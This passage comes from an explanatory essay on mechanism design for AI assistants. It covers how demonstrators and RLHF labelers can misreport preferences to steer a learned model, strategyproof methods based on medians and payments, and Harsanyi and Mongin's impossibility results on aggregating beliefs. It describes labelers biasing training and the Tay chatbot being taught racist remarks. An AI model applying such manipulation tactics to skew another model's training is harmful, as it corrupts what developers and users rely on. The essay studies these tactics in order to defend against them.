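The robot's learned behaviour therefore has, on average, the same features as the average demonstration. People can bias this average by exaggerating, just as they can bias the mean of their favourite wall heights. Suppose Ana wants the robot to spend six hours in ten on the dunes and Ben wants it to spend two. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot learns to spend four. If Ana works on the dunes for all ten hours and Ben stays honest, the average is six, which is what she wants. In general, to get their own ideal, one of N demonstrators would aim for N times that ideal minus the total of what everyone else demonstrates, which for Ana is 2 × 6 − 2 = 10.

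Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find a useful lie efficiently under this method, so the difficulty of the computation doesn't protect the method from manipulation, as it might protect other rules. Finding the trajectory that comes closest to the target is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the task. The liar must still know or guess what the others will demonstrate.

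Fickinger and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two people and a robot on a 5 by 6 grid, with trajectories of 40 steps. The squares differ in three features, which the second person weights at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cares only about the first feature, which the second person also likes, the second person does best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cares only about the third feature, which the second person doesn't value, the solver finds a misleading demonstration that serves the second person better than an honest one. The robot then infers a different reward and takes a different path than it would after an honest demonstration.

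So the best demonstration depends on who else is teaching, as the theorem predicts. But both people were simulated and a program searched for the lie, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would find one.

### Demonstrations with real consequences

A misleading demonstration usually costs the demonstrator something. If Ana spends all ten hours on the dunes when she would rather spend six, her own drains stay blocked. Fickinger and colleagues call a game *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own work to make lying unattractive. Each person i now chooses a demonstration to maximise

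$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}[R_i(\tau_R)]$$

where $\tau_R$ is the robot's trajectory and $\beta$ is the weight that the person puts on the direct consequences of the demonstration, compared with those of the robot's later work.

Suppose each step of the task brings a whole-number reward between 0 and M. The second paper states that if β is greater than M, every learning method is safe from manipulation. This is correct for a task with one step. An honest demonstration is one that brings the person the highest reward, so a dishonest one earns at least 1 less, which lowers their payoff by at least β. The robot's action can't be worth more than M to them, so lying would leave them worse off.

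But the bound should grow with the length of the task. Over T steps, the robot's trajectory can be worth up to TM, while a misleading demonstration may still give up a reward of only 1, so β must be greater than TM for the argument to hold. Using average rewards instead of totals doesn't change this, because a person may then lose as little as β/T by lying and could gain M.

The smaller bound fails in the following ten-hour task. Ana values an hour of work on the dunes at 2, on the drains at 1 and on the road at 0, so M is 2, and β is 3. The robot looks only at the first hour of each person's demonstration. It then spends ten hours on the job that most people started with, or does nothing if there is a tie. Of the other two people, one starts with the drains and the other with the road. If Ana starts with the dunes, there is a three-way tie and the robot does nothing. If she starts with the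 drains, she gives up 1, which β multiplies into a loss of 3, and gets ten hours of robot work worth 10. If the whole task lasted only one hour, she would still lose 3 by the same lie but gain only 1.

When rewards aren't whole numbers, the bound also depends on the gap in value between a person's best and second-best options. For a one-step task, β must be greater than M divided by that gap. If Ana values the dunes at 1 and the drains at 0.9, β must be greater than 10. People who are nearly indifferent between their top two options lose little by lying, so β must be larger to keep them honest.

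A smaller β still removes some of the reasons to lie. Fickinger and colleagues consider a plurality vote among three people over three options, with ties broken at random and each person's utilities adding up to 1. If votes have no direct consequences (β = 0), a voter could have a reason to lie for 1/3 of all possible utilities. This share falls to 1/9 if each voter also receives the value of the option they vote for (β = 1).

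A short calculation confirms both figures. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the voter's utilities, from highest to lowest. A lie can help only when the other two people vote for the voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then leads to a three-way tie, which gives the voter an average utility of 1/3, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. With β = 0, lying is worthwhile if $u_2$ is above 1/3. With β = 1, it is worthwhile only if $2u_2$ is greater than $u_1 + 1/3$. For example, a voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie when β = 0, since 0.4 is more than 0.33, but not when β = 1, since 0.8 is less than 0.83. The share of possible utilities for which lying is worthwhile is 1/(6β + 3), so β must be more than 16 to bring it below 1%. The earlier paper gives the reduction in this share from β = 0 to β = 1 as 1/9, but it should be 2/9.

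In the second paper's gridworld simulation, the strategic person becomes honest once β is above about 100, and the robot's work then produces a much higher total reward for the two people. This threshold isn't directly comparable with the bounds above, because the solver scores the robot's work by how far its features are from the person's ideal, not by the reward.

Few assistants will meet the condition. If Ana operates the robot for one day and it then runs for 100 days, β is about 0.01. The more useful the robot will be after it has learned, the more people gain by misleading it. Longer demonstrations help, but meanwhile the robot is working for one person rather than the group.

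The consequences must also depend on the preferences that the robot is trying to learn. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from users' messages, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where abuse would have had bad consequences for them. That is probably true, but fear of an employer would also stop people from expressing sincere preferences that the employer dislikes. Blocked drains don't have this problem, because Ana's dislike of them is part of what the robot needs to learn.

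### What a demonstrated favourite leaves unknown

An honest demonstration shows what a person likes most, but not by how much. Suppose Ana values work on the dunes at 0.6, the drains at 0.4 and the road at 0, while Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The drains are the best choice for the group, with a total of 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others. But Ana always demonstrates the dunes and Ben the road, so the robot never sees anyone choose the drains. It would see the same behaviour if each of them valued the drains at 0.01 and their own favourite at 0.99.

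Fickinger and colleagues study this problem as a *bandit*, a standard model in which someone chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of actions. In each round, the robot either acts or hands control to a person. When a person acts, the robot sees which action they choose but not what it is worth to them. If the robot serves one person who never makes mistakes, it can learn the best action just by watching. If it serves several people, it may never find the best action for the group, and the loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

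People are more honest about their favourites when the robot watches them for longer. Suppose each person has control for T rounds and the robot then acts once. Ana can gain at most 0.6 from the robot's action, and she loses at least 0.2 every time she chooses something other than her favourite, the dunes. If T is more than 30 and she is honest less than 90% of the time, she lies more than three times and loses more than she could gain.

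To learn more than people's favourites, the papers propose a scheme of shared control. In each round every person picks an action, but the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't picked it before. People who prefer to get their rewards sooner will pick their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. An action earns one point from each person who picks it in the first round, half a point in the second, a third of a point in the third, and so on. After each round there is a small chance that the robot stops early and picks an action completely at random, and this chance adds up to one half over the whole process. If the robot doesn't stop early, it chooses an action at the end with probability proportional to the action's points.

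Nobody can improve the final draw for themselves by lying, because drawing in proportion to points is the same as picking one person at random and then drawing from their list, with the best odds for the option they listed first. This is one of the honest lotteries that Gibbard's theorem allows.

In the example, the dunes and the road each earn 1⅓ points and the drains earn 1, so the robot chooses the drains only about 30% of the time once early stops are included. The expected total is 0.66, compared with 0.6 for drawing one person's favourite at random and 0.8 for always choosing the drains.

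The scheme helps more when there are many actions. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with $m$ actions, the ratio of the best possible total to the scheme's expected total is at most a constant times $\sqrt{m \log m}$, whereas for a random choice the ratio can be as high as $m$. But the robot still learns only a ranking, so it can't tell whether Ana values the drains at 0.4 or 0.01, and that determines whether they are a good compromise.

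### Labels used to train language models

Companies that build language models usually train them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Labelers compare pairs of answers, a program estimates from their choices how good any answer is, and the company trains the model to give answers with high estimates. A label has almost no direct consequence for the labeler, so β is close to zero here. A label also mixes values with beliefs, as Ana's +20 for the wall does.

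Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k labelers who each compare n pairs of answers that the developer has chosen in advance. Each answer has known features, and its reward to a labeler is a weighted sum of them. An honest labeler prefers answer a to answer b with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

where r is that labeler's true reward, so they almost always pick the better answer when the difference is large and are close to guessing when it is small. A dishonest labeler follows the same formula with a false reward.

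A method is strategyproof here if no labeler can expect to get a model that is better under their true reward by labeling according to a false reward. It is ε-strategyproof if a labeler can gain at most ε by doing so.

Existing methods don't meet this standard, as a small example from the paper shows. Answer a scores ½ on each of two features, while answer b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. The total reward is 1 for a and ¾ for b, so a method that maximises the total picks a, which is worth ½ to labeler 1. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the reported total for a falls to ½ while the total for b stays at ¾, so the method picks b, which is worth ¾ to labeler 1. A similar lie works against methods that try to maximise the reward of the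 worst-off labeler.

The harm can be much greater than this. Suppose ten labelers each value answer a at about 0.1, for a total of about 1. An eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from answer b, which is worth nothing to anyone else. Answer b also scores almost 1 on a feature nobody cares about, such as the use of bullet points. If the eleventh labeler claims to care about bullet points as strongly as the method allows, with a weight of 1, b narrowly wins, and the group's total value falls from about 1 to 0.01.

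One person can outweigh the other ten in this example only because the ten care far less than the maximum the method lets them report. Lowering that maximum for everyone would prevent this particular lie, but the method would then ignore some people who really do care that much.

### The price of strategyproof training

Preventing these lies can reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labelers. With ten labelers, such a method could lose 90% of that welfare.

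The proof turns a vote into a training problem. Each option becomes an answer with its own feature, so labelers can rank the answers in any order. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a rule, if it doesn't use chance, must either follow one labeler or choose between only two answers. Suppose the method follows one of ten labelers, and that labeler's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other nine. Another answer may be worth almost 1 to that labeler and 1 to each of the others. The method then achieves a total value of about 1 when it could have achieved almost 10. A method that chooses between only two answers does even worse if everyone finds both nearly worthless.

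Randomizing doesn't improve the worst case, in which each labeler's favourite answer is nearly worthless to the others, but they all have the same second choice and value it almost as much as their favourite. Random dictatorship, which only picks favourites, can't select that second choice. A vote between two answers can select it only if it is one of the two, which is unlikely when there are many possible answers.

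This is a limit on what a developer can guarantee, not an estimate of the usual loss. If all the labelers had the same favourite, following any one of them would cause no loss. But a developer who wants to train on the views of people who disagree can't rely on them sharing a favourite.

### A method based on the median

To get a better guarantee, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, from the lowest possible level to the highest. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, first finds the weights that make each labeler's comparisons most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), along with a range of other weights that fit those comparisons reasonably well. For each feature, it then takes the median weight across labelers. Because the estimates are uncertain, there are many possible medians, and the method picks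 the model whose lowest reward across them is highest.

If the method knew the reported weights exactly, each labeler would do best by reporting honestly. When the model can adjust each feature separately, it should push a feature as high as possible if the median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. The choice depends only on the sign of the median, which a labeler can't change in their favour by lying, for the same reason that nobody gains by misreporting a favourite wall height under the median rule.

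In practice the method must estimate the weights from noisy labels, so an honest labeler with a weak preference might seem to have the opposite one and therefore has a small reason to exaggerate. The paper shows that the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The comparisons must also cover the full range of answers the model might learn to give, because a lie could lead to any of them. Exaggerating a preference without reversing it doesn't weaken the method's welfare guarantee, since it only makes the direction of the labeler's true preference easier to detect.

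The median's ability to prevent lies depends mostly on the assumption that features are independent, and it fails when there are trade-offs between them. In the earlier example with answers a and b, the model could get more of the first feature only by giving up some of the second, which made lying worthwhile. Suppose three labelers must choose between the same two answers, and their weights on the two features are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.4). The medians are 1 and 0.4, which give a score of 0.7 for a and 0.75 for b, so b wins. The third labeler prefers a, which is worth 0.3 to them compared with 0.15 for b. If they report (0.2, 1), the second median rises to 1 and a wins. Real answers have many such trade-offs. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very thorough.

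The paper also gives an upper limit on how much welfare the method loses when labelers are honest. Part of this limit comes from errors in the estimates and grows with the number of labelers unless each does more comparisons. With ten times as many labelers, each would need to do 100 times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

The other part comes from using the median instead of the mean. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the method approaches the best possible model as labelers and comparisons increase. This can't be true of every group, because the proof in the March 2025 version assumes that the median weight gets close to the mean as the group grows, which doesn't happen if opinion is lopsided. Suppose two thirds of labelers mildly prefer short answers, with a weight of −1, and one third strongly need long ones, with a weight of +5. The mean is +1, so long answers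 are better for the group as a whole. But the median, like a majority vote, doesn't depend on how strongly the minority feels. It stays at −1 however many labelers there are, so the model learns to write short answers.

That version of the paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on real labels.

### Charging groups for their influence on a model

Payments can deal with trade-offs and with strong minorities. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), several groups each report a reward for every possible answer, and a developer trains one model to maximise the total. Without payments, a group can gain by understating how much it likes one answer, because the model then gives more probability to answers the group likes better. The paper proves that honesty fails under a certain mathematical condition, which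 it argues will usually hold.

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several payment schemes for RLHF, many of which extend VCG. The two-answer example shows how such a scheme would work. Treat the labelers as two groups, and their rewards as amounts of money. If both groups are honest, the model gives answer a, and group 1 pays nothing because group 2 would have chosen a anyway. If group 1 lies to get answer b, it costs group 2 its ½, so group 1 has to pay ½. It ends up with ¾ − ½ = ¼, compared with ½ if it is honest. (Group 2 pays ¼ in the honest case, because group 1 alone would have chosen b.)

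So payments let the developer keep the model with the highest total reward, which the median method can't do in general. But they have the weaknesses of VCG, including collusion and groups that can't afford to pay. Calculating them may also take a lot of computation. A group's payment depends on how well the others would have done without it, and the direct way to find that out is to train another model for each group. If training only roughly maximises the total, the usual proof that honesty is best no longer applies exactly. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real uses.

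A developer might choose payments for a few organisations that share a model and already have a contract with each other. For thousands of individual labelers, a median is easier to run, provided the features are close to independent.

Another approach, by Hao and Duan, gives more weight over time to the labelers who prove most accurate. This suits questions with a right answer, but labelers' answers to questions of taste can't be checked for accuracy. Other training methods tolerate a limited fraction of corrupted labels, which protects against a few malicious labelers but not against a whole group who each exaggerate a little.

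### Whether real labelers misreport

There is little evidence that labelers do this. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might try to spread narratives they favour, but offer no data on whether any have. They also cite Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that standard RLHF combines labels as the Borda count does, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters rank it above the others. Voters can manipulate that rule by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last, so labelers could have a reason to lie.

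Tay is the closest real case, but not a very close one. Its users were showing it what they found funny, so many may not have been misreporting anything. They did show that people will flood a system with extreme examples when they lose nothing by it. A paid labeler who is one of a thousand, and may never use the model, has little to gain from a careful lie, but an advocacy group or a company that will depend on the model has much more to gain.

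Misreporting would be hard to detect from the labels alone. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a dishonest labeler chooses false weights and then labels consistently with them, so the labels look exactly like those of an honest person with those weights. Unusual or very confident labels are therefore not proof of lying, and a developer who removed them would also remove labels from people who sincerely hold minority preferences.

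A developer could better detect dishonest labeling by asking randomly chosen labelers to compare the same pairs of answers. The developer would tell some that their labels will train a model only they will use, and the others that their labels will train a shared one. Labelers have no reason to label dishonestly for their own model, so a difference between the two groups would be a warning sign of dishonest labeling. It would not be conclusive, because people may sincerely want a shared model to behave differently from a private one.

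The developer could then tell some of the shared model's labelers that most others prefer long answers, and tell the rest that most prefer short ones. Labels should move towards the reported majority if labelers are influenced by what is popular, and away from it if they are trying to pull the average back towards what they want.

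## Why differing beliefs break the weighted sum

Even if everyone reports honestly, the assistant still has to turn the reports into one decision. The obvious way is to add up what each plan is worth to each person and choose the plan with the highest total. A theorem by Harsanyi gives a strong reason to do this when people have the same beliefs, but its premises conflict when their beliefs differ.

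### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem dates from 1955 and is about lotteries, meaning plans whose outcomes have known odds. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is indifferent. He proved that the group's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant:

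$$u_0(x) = \sum_i a_i\, u_i(x) + b$$

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that using lotteries also assumes everyone faces the same odds, so people can differ in what they want but not in what they expect.

The theorem holds for a geometric reason. For a group of two, Ana and Ben, we can plot each lottery as a point in a room. Its position on the floor shows Ana's expected utility in one direction and Ben's in the other, and its height shows the group's. Two lotteries above the same spot on the floor are equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben, so the group must be indifferent between them. They must therefore have the same height, which means the points form a single sheet.

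Suppose a fair coin decides between two lotteries. Everyone agrees on the coin's odds, so Ana, Ben and the group each value the toss at the average of their values for the two lotteries. The point for the toss therefore lies midway between the points for the lotteries, and coins with other odds give the other points on the straight line between them. A sheet that contains the whole line between any two of its points is flat, so its height, the group's value, is a constant plus a fixed weight times Ana's value plus a fixed weight times Ben's.

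The weights can't be negative if the group also has every preference that all its members share. They are all positive if the group prefers one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference. The theorem doesn't otherwise restrict the weights. In the sea-wall example they are all 1, because utility is money and the three landowners count equally.

Pivato and Tchouante (2022) note in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that Harsanyi took the theorem as a strong argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one with the greatest total welfare. The argument is appealing because none of the theorem's premises involves adding anything up.

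### Two verdicts on the sea wall

If the landowners agreed on the chance of a flood, the assistant could take expected values and add across people in either order. Suppose all three put the chance at 0.5. The wall's expected value is then +20 for Ana, +20 for Ben and −10 for Chen, a total of +30. If the assistant instead adds up their values in each state first, the totals are +90 with a flood and −30 without one, and the expected value is again +30.

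With their actual beliefs of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the order matters.

| Method | Calculation | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up each person's own expected value | 20 − 12 + 6 | +14 | build |
| Add up the values in each state, then apply the average belief of 0.233 | 21 − 23 | −2 | don't build |

Neither calculation contains a mistake. The first evaluates the wall ex ante, using each person's own beliefs, while the second starts from ex post welfare and applies one belief for the whole group. On the second method, the wall is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 0.25. The result is close enough that giving Ana's forecast slightly more weight than the others' would reverse it.

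A group with a single belief could also reach the first total. If it valued the wall at +90 in a flood and −30 otherwise, and put the chance of a flood at 0.367, it would expect +14. But this is a strange belief. The sum weights each person's probability by their stake in the wall, and the wall is worth less to Chen in a flood than in dry weather, so 0.367 is two thirds of Ana's probability plus two thirds of Ben's minus one third of Chen's. The group's probability of a flood would therefore fall if Chen's rose. And if Chen's land lay elsewhere, so that he gained 30 from the wall in a flood and lost 10 in dry weather, the group's probability would drop to 0.26 even though nobody's beliefs about the weather had changed.

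Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, exclude beliefs like this one. They assume that the group's belief depends only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief that all its members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. They prove that, under these assumptions, the group's belief must always be that of one fixed member.

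In 1995, the economist Philippe Mongin used Savage's theory to show that a similar problem arises even if the group can form its belief in any way. His paper *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a version with a shorter proof, in which an act can lead to a lottery with known odds in each state.

### Why the sum has no single belief behind it

Ana and Ben value the wall identically, but each would rather receive money than see the other receive it. Suppose the assistant can also pay 10 from a fund to either of them, in one state or in both. The table shows what each payment adds to the sum of their expected values.

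| | Paid only in a flood | Paid only if dry | Paid in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to Ana | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 to Ben | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The last column shows that the group values 10 for Ana and 10 for Ben equally. If the group had a single belief about the flood, the two rows would be identical, since each entry would be 10 times the probability of the state. But the first row fits a flood probability of 0.5 and the second fits 0.1. Giving Ana more weight than Ben doesn't remove the conflict, because it multiplies every entry in her row by the same number. Flood and dry still count equally in her row and 1 to 9 in his. The rows stop conflicting only if one person has a weight of zero.

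Suppose there are two plans for the fund. The first pays 10 to Ana if there is a flood and 10 to Ben if it stays dry. The second pays 4 to Ana and 8 to Ben whatever happens. Ana expects 5 from the first plan and 4 from the second, and Ben expects 9 and 8, so both prefer the first. But the second plan pays out 12 in total in each state, while the first pays out only 10. A group that values money equally whoever gets it should therefore prefer the second plan, whatever it believes about the weather, yet the ex ante Pareto principle requires it to choose the first. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) presents this as a conflict between two kinds of dominance, being better for every person and being better in every state.

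The general proof has the same structure. The geometric argument still works when people disagree about the weather, as long as they agree about the odds of a coin. So the Pareto principle still makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. Set everyone's utility for some baseline outcome at 0, and consider an act that gives outcome x in state s and the baseline in every other state. If the group has its own probabilities $p_0$ and utilities $u_0$, then

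$$p_0(s)\,u_0(x) = \sum_i a_i\, p_i(s)\, u_i(x)$$

The left side is one product of a probability and a utility, and the right side is a sum of such products. Adding up both sides over all the states gives $u_0(x) = \sum_i a_i u_i(x)$, because everyone's probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this for $u_0(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_i a_i\,[\,p_0(s) - p_i(s)\,]\,u_i(x) = 0$$

for every state and every outcome. If people's values are different enough that the terms can't cancel, each term must be zero. So each person either has the same probabilities as the group or has a weight of zero.

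For the landowners, this would mean the group could either adopt a flood probability of 0.5 and ignore Ben and Chen, or adopt 0.1 and ignore Ana. Adopting any probability in between would require ignoring all three.

### The exact conditions

Here, people's utilities are "different enough" if they are *affinely independent*, meaning that nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Equivalently, for each person there is a pair of lotteries where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. The landowners' utilities meet this condition because each landowner cares only about their own payment from the fund.

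Mongin proves that if utilities are affinely independent, the group must take its probabilities from one person. Similarly, if nobody's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', the group must take its utilities from one person. This second condition requires at least as many states as people. When both conditions hold, the same person supplies the probabilities and the utilities, and is therefore a dictator.

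These results use versions of the Pareto principle that apply only when everyone agrees. A stronger version says the group should also prefer one act to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. Even a dictatorship breaks this version. If the group always shares Ana's preferences, it is indifferent whenever she is, but the stronger version requires it to follow Ben if he has a preference. The stronger version allows independent utilities only if everyone has the same beliefs, and independent beliefs only if any two people's utilities are the same or exactly opposite, apart from scale and starting point.

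If two people's beliefs differ at all, and their values are neither the same nor opposite in this sense, only a dictatorship satisfies the weaker principle and nothing satisfies the stronger one. With three or more people, there are exceptions. The original sea-wall decision is one. Ben's values for the wall match Ana's, and Chen's are −½ times Ana's, which is why a single belief of 0.367 could reproduce the sum. This exception disappears once the assistant can also make payments from the fund.

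The theorem applies to small disagreements as well as large ones, but small ones matter less in practice. In the example with the fund, Ana and Ben would both give up sure payments, totalling almost 14 between them, for a bet that pays out 10. If Ben's flood probability were 0.49 instead of 0.1, they would both take the bet only if the sure payments totalled less than 10.1. An assistant whose principals nearly agree can therefore use either method of adding without losing much on bets like this one.

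Using ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers only partly avoids the problem. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of a flood is between 0.3 and 0.6, Ben thinks it is between 0.05 and 0.4, and each prefers one plan to another only if it does better under every probability in their range. A 2016 result of Danan and colleagues lets the group count both people if its own range lies where theirs overlap, between 0.3 and 0.4. But the group would then have no preference between many pairs of plans.

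But people rarely find every probability in a range equally plausible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) studies people who demand less of a plan under the probabilities they find less plausible. It proves that the group must give someone a weight of zero unless there is a probability that everybody considers most plausible. If Ana finds 0.5 most plausible and Ben finds 0.1 most plausible, the group must give one of them a weight of zero, even though their ranges overlap.

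### Letting values depend on the state

Mongin also considered avoiding the problem by dropping the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. That assumption is often false. Life insurance is a standard example, because money is worth something different to a living person than to that person's estate.

The contradiction disappears if utility may depend on the state in any way. As the table shows, the group can value 10 for Ben at 1 in a flood and at 9 in dry weather, and these values need not reflect probabilities. The weighted sum then has the same form as each person's expected utility and satisfies every version of the Pareto principle.

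The drawback of this solution is that people's choices no longer reveal their probabilities. Ana is indifferent between receiving a payment if there is a flood and receiving the same payment if it stays dry. She may think the two are equally likely and value money equally in both, or she may think a flood has a probability of 0.1 and value money nine times as much if one happens. Her choices would be the same either way. Mongin therefore thinks this solution keeps the group rational only by giving up the idea that its choices reflect beliefs.

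To recover the beliefs, the assistant could use a method from Karni, Schmeidler and Vind. It would ask Ana what she would choose if the probability of a flood were, say, 0.5. If she would still value the two payments equally, her own probability must be 0.5. If she would value the flood payment nine times as highly as the other, her own probability must be 0.1. Mongin doubts that people can always make sense of questions about what they would prefer if they held different beliefs.

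Once beliefs have a definite meaning again, much of the impossibility returns. Mongin proves that if people's utilities are affinely independent in each of several states, the group must take the relative probabilities of those states from one person. He calls this a local result because the condition may hold in only some states. Suppose that in good weather one holidaymaker cares only about whether to climb or canoe, and another only about whether to picnic or swim, but in bad weather neither cares about any of the four. The group would then have to take the relative probabilities of different kinds of good weather from one person, but the theorem would not restrict its beliefs about bad weather.

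Mongin also gives an example with three people and three states, in which each person rules out a different state and thinks the other two equally likely. The group gives each state a probability of one third and satisfies the Pareto principle without following any one person. This works because the three people's utilities in each state are not independent. Letting values depend on the state therefore creates more exceptions, but an assistant can't rely on its principals fitting one of them.

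### Agreement for opposite reasons

If changing the theory of utility doesn't remove the conflict, something may be wrong with the Pareto principle itself. In a 1997 paper, Mongin called agreement on an act *spurious unanimity* when it arises only because differences in values and in beliefs cancel out. Ana and Chen's agreement about the wall is an example, because it depends on their different expectations of a flood.

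Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, the duel has an expected value of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, so both prefer to fight, and by the Pareto principle the group should prefer it too.

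No shared belief could lead both men to this choice, because the first wants to fight only if he believes his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second only if he believes the first man's chance is below 1/6. They can't both be right. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4, so the fight is certain to leave them worse off in total. Yet the sum of their expected utilities is +0.2 when each man's is calculated from his own beliefs.

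Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, and leave open whether there is another. They compare the duel to an earlier example by Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option, although another has higher expected utility when calculated from the panel's average utilities and average probabilities. Raiffa thought the panel should follow the averages.

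Mongin's general argument rests on the difference between value judgements and factual judgements. The Pareto principle requires respect for people's preferences because each person has authority over their own values, which nobody else is entitled to correct. People have no such authority over facts, since evidence can show that a belief about floods, for example, is wrong, and an observer ought to examine it. But a preference between two acts usually depends on both kinds of judgement, so the ex ante Pareto principle protects people's beliefs from criticism along with their values.

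This can go wrong even when people agree about the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a flood probability of 0.1, and each consults a different forecasting service that, like the one described earlier, is right nine times in ten. Both services issue flood warnings, so Ana and Ben each move to 0.5 without knowing about the other's warning. Both now favour holding a fair on the beach, where each would gain 20 if it stays dry and lose 15 in a flood, for an expected gain of 2.5. But if the services make their mistakes independently, the probability of a flood given both warnings is 0.9, and the expected result is a loss of 11.5 each. An assistant that knew about both warnings should reject the plan, even though both of its principals want it. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same difficulty for weaker versions of the Pareto principle that apply only when people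 agree about the probabilities.

In this case the assistant can tell Ana and Ben about each other's warnings, and they will change their minds. Cases are harder when people still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

### The case for respecting agreement anyway

The best defence of the ex ante principle is that the landowners will gain or lose from the decision. If they all want a plan, understand that they expect different things from it, and would bear all the consequences themselves, an assistant that refuses it imposes a different plan that none of them wants. To justify that, the assistant has to claim that its belief should count for more than theirs in a matter that is theirs to decide.

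An example in Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005) helps to show where this defence applies. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires that the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three would deny damages. But two of the three accept each condition, so a panel that votes on the conditions separately will award damages against the wishes of every member.

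Nehring argues that such a panel may override its members' agreement, because judges share a responsibility for deciding correctly and have no personal interest in the outcome. When people have a personal interest, he finds the Pareto principle compelling. The landowners are closer to this case. A trustee who invests for a family is harder to classify, because the family will gain or lose the money but may have appointed the trustee to get the facts right.

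How much the assistant has to claim about the facts also depends on the plan. It can object to the duel without any view about who will win, because the total is −4 either way. But if Ana and Chen were the only landowners, the wall's total value would be +30 in a flood and −10 if it stayed dry, so the assistant would need its own estimate of the chance of a flood to say whether their agreement led to a good decision. The wall is worth −6 with Chen's belief of 0.1 but +2 with their average belief of 0.3, so people who agree spuriously can still agree on the better plan.

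The argument against the principle also relies on a sharper distinction between facts and values than exists. Mongin himself points out that people dislike a hole in the ozone layer because of what they believe it will do, and that a fortune is worth less to someone who knows they will die tomorrow. Ex post judgements of outcomes can therefore contain disputed beliefs too. If Ana and Chen disagreed about how much damage diverted water does, "a wall with a flood" would not be a single agreed outcome, and the assistant would have to divide it into several more detailed states. Mongin concludes that ex post reasoning is poorly justified, but that ex ante reasoning is even less justified.

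Ex ante judgement has one practical advantage, which Mongin acknowledges. It requires only people's preferences. He describes an insurer who asks a panel of experts which policy to sell. The insurer doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities but can still ask which policies they prefer. Similarly, an assistant can calculate +14 from the three figures +20, −12 and +6, but to calculate −2 it needs each landowner's values and beliefs separately. According to Pivato and Tchouante, this is one reason Duffie and Sprumont reject the attempt to separate the two. If a person's utility may depend on the state, their preferences don't show which part comes from belief.

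Given these points, the ex ante principle is strongest for people who have compared their evidence, know why they agree, and are risking only what belongs to them. The contradiction remains even for such a group, because the assistant still can't respect every agreement, give weight to everyone's welfare and hold a single set of beliefs at once.

### Which premise to give up

The least attractive choice is to follow only one person. This satisfies the weaker Pareto principle and gives the group a coherent belief, but it makes the other principals' reports pointless. Each remaining choice leads to a different kind of rule.

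| Premise given up | Rule that results | Verdict on the sea wall |
|---|---|---|
| The group acts on a single belief | First rule: judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs | +14, build |
| The group follows agreement that rests on different beliefs | Second rule: judge everyone's interests by one pooled belief | −2 with the average belief, don't build |
| The group follows agreement that no shared belief could support | Third rule: count agreement only where a shared belief could support it | none, because Ben objects |

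The first rule keeps the full ex ante Pareto principle. But as Pivato and Tchouante note, the group's decisions then no longer maximise expected utility for any one set of beliefs and values, so the group may accept less money in every state, as Ana and Ben did with the fund.

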